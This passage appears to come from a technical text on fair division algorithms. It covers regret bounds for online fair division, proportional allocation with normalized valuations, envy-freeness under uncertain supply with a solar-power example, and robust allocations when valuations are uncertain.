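In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, agent 1 values two types of item at 2 and 3, and agent 2 values both at 1. The best fair policy gives agent 2 every item of the first type and agent 1 every item of the second, so agent 2 gets exactly half of its total value. But if agent 2 valued the second type at 1.01, it would also be entitled to about 0.5% of those items. To detect this difference, the food bank has to give agent 2 about 10,000 items of the second type, each worth 2 more to agent 1 than to agent 2. No algorithm can avoid this, so the exponent 2/3 is the best possible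 in general.

Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning*, reduce the regret under proportionality to about √T when the allocator knows that each agent's average values add up to 1. Agent i's constraint is then Σ_j v_ij x_ij ≥ 1/n, which involves only goods that the agent receives, so the allocator keeps learning their values. The algorithm solves new programs for every item, and its running time grows exponentially with the numbers of agents and types. Schiffer and Zhang prove that T^(2/3) regret remains the best possible under envy-freeness, because agents still have to compare their bundles with what others receive.

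These guarantees don't fully carry over to a separate allocator. Schiffer and Zhang prove that when u = v, a small change in the values changes the best fair total only slightly. With a separate table, a small change can greatly reduce the optimum. Suppose two agents value goods A and B equally, and the allocator gains 1 if agent 1 gets A and 1 if agent 2 gets B. That division is fair and has an efficiency of 2. But if each agent values the other's good even slightly more than its own, the best fair efficiency is 1. An allocator that can't rule this out has to accept an efficiency of 1, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

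The problem disappears if some division gives every agent clearly more than its guarantee. Mixing a little of that division into the optimum gives every constraint some slack, and the allocator loses efficiency in proportion to the amount mixed in. In the inheritance example, the two children can each get 5.89 instead of the guaranteed 5, which leaves room for small errors in their values.

In another version of the problem, the allocator sees all the agents' values for each divisible good when it arrives, but knows nothing about later goods. *Fair and Efficient Online Allocations with Normalized Valuations* (Gkatzelis, Psomas and Tan, 2021) shows that if there are two agents and each agent's values add up to 1 across all the goods, dividing each good in proportion to the squares of their values always gives a proportional allocation by the end. If they value a good at 0.3 and 0.1, they get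 90% and 10% of it. This rule reaches at least 89.4% of the highest total value. A refined version reaches 91.6%, and no proportional method can guarantee more than 93.3%.

### Uncertain supply

The amount to be divided may also be uncertain. Buermann, Gerding and Rastegari (2020), in *Fair Allocation of Resources with Uncertain Availability*, consider two households that share solar panels. The panels produce 0.2 kWh if the day is cloudy, which has probability 2/3, and 0.4 kWh if it is sunny. The households agree in advance how to divide the electricity in each case.

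If the values are linear, uncertainty doesn't make the problem harder. The allocator treats cloudy-day power and sunny-day power as two goods and multiplies their values by the probabilities. Envy-freeness then holds on average over the weather, and the program remains linear. The equal split maximises the agents' total value, because each household must expect the same amount of power. An allocator with its own table may gain more from a different split. Suppose it gains 1 for each kWh that household 1 uses on cloudy days or household 2 uses on sunny days. It can give all the cloudy-day power to household 1 and all the sunny-day power to household 2. Both expect 0.133 kWh, so neither is envious, and the allocator's efficiency is twice that of the equal split.

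In Buermann and colleagues' original example, the households' needs are limited. Household 1's value rises linearly to 5 at 0.3 kWh and household 2's to 1 at 0.2 kWh, after which more energy adds no value.

| Division | Household 1, cloudy | Household 1, sunny | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraints | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.06 |
| Equal split | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.89 |
| Envy-free on average | 0.075 | 0.3 | 3.08 |

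Household 2 gets the rest each time. In the last division, household 1 would envy household 2 on cloudy days and household 2 would envy household 1 on sunny days, but neither envies the other on average.

With such values, finding the best division that is envy-free on average is *strongly NP-hard*, meaning it is hard even if all the numbers are small. The proof turns each possible supply into a box and each agent's limit into an item to pack. A target total can be reached only if every agent gets exactly its limit. If an agent's amount were split between two days, an agent with a lower limit could use both parts and would envy the first agent. Each amount must therefore fit into one box, and deciding whether such a packing exists is a known hard problem.

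As with other values that level off, the proportionality constraints stay linear but the envy-freeness constraints don't. This is because agents can use only a limited amount, not because the supply is uncertain. For envy-freeness, Buermann and colleagues give an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each pair of agents at each possible supply.

### Checking the answer against errors

An optimal division usually meets some fairness constraints exactly, so even a small error in the values can make it unfair. Suppose each of child 2's values could be off by up to 0.2. If the farm is really worth 4.8 to child 2, the house 3.2 and the savings 1.8, child 2's bundle is worth 4.68, which is less than half of the child's total, 4.9.

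A simple check is to change the values within their likely errors and solve the program again. Over this range of values for child 2, the best division always has the same form, with child 2's share of the farm varying between 56% and 65% and the parent's efficiency between 11.77 and 12.21. If small changes moved whole goods between the children or greatly reduced efficiency, the parent should get better estimates before dividing anything.

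The allocator can also build a safety margin into the program. If v_ij may be off by up to δ_ij in either direction, agent i's bundle is proportional for all possible values when

Σ_j v_ij (x_ij − 1/n) − Σ_j δ_ij d_ij ≥ 0,

where the extra variable d_ij must be at least x_ij − 1/n and at least 1/n − x_ij. For envy-freeness, x_kj replaces 1/n, with separate extra variables for each pair of agents. All these constraints are linear, and the equal split satisfies them. With errors of up to 0.2 in both children's values, the program gives child 2 the savings and 64.6% of the farm. The parent's efficiency is 11.77, so the protection costs 0.23.

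If the allocator trusts only the order in which each agent ranks the goods, it can require what Aziz and Ye call *robust envy-freeness*, meaning that no agent would be envious under any values with the same ranking. For a fixed list of goods, this is again a set of linear constraints. For every k, agent i's shares of its k favourite goods must add up to at least as much as any other agent's shares of those goods. In the inheritance example, this leads to the same division as the eating method. That division is worth 10.5 to the parent, 1.5 less than when the parent can rely on the exact values.
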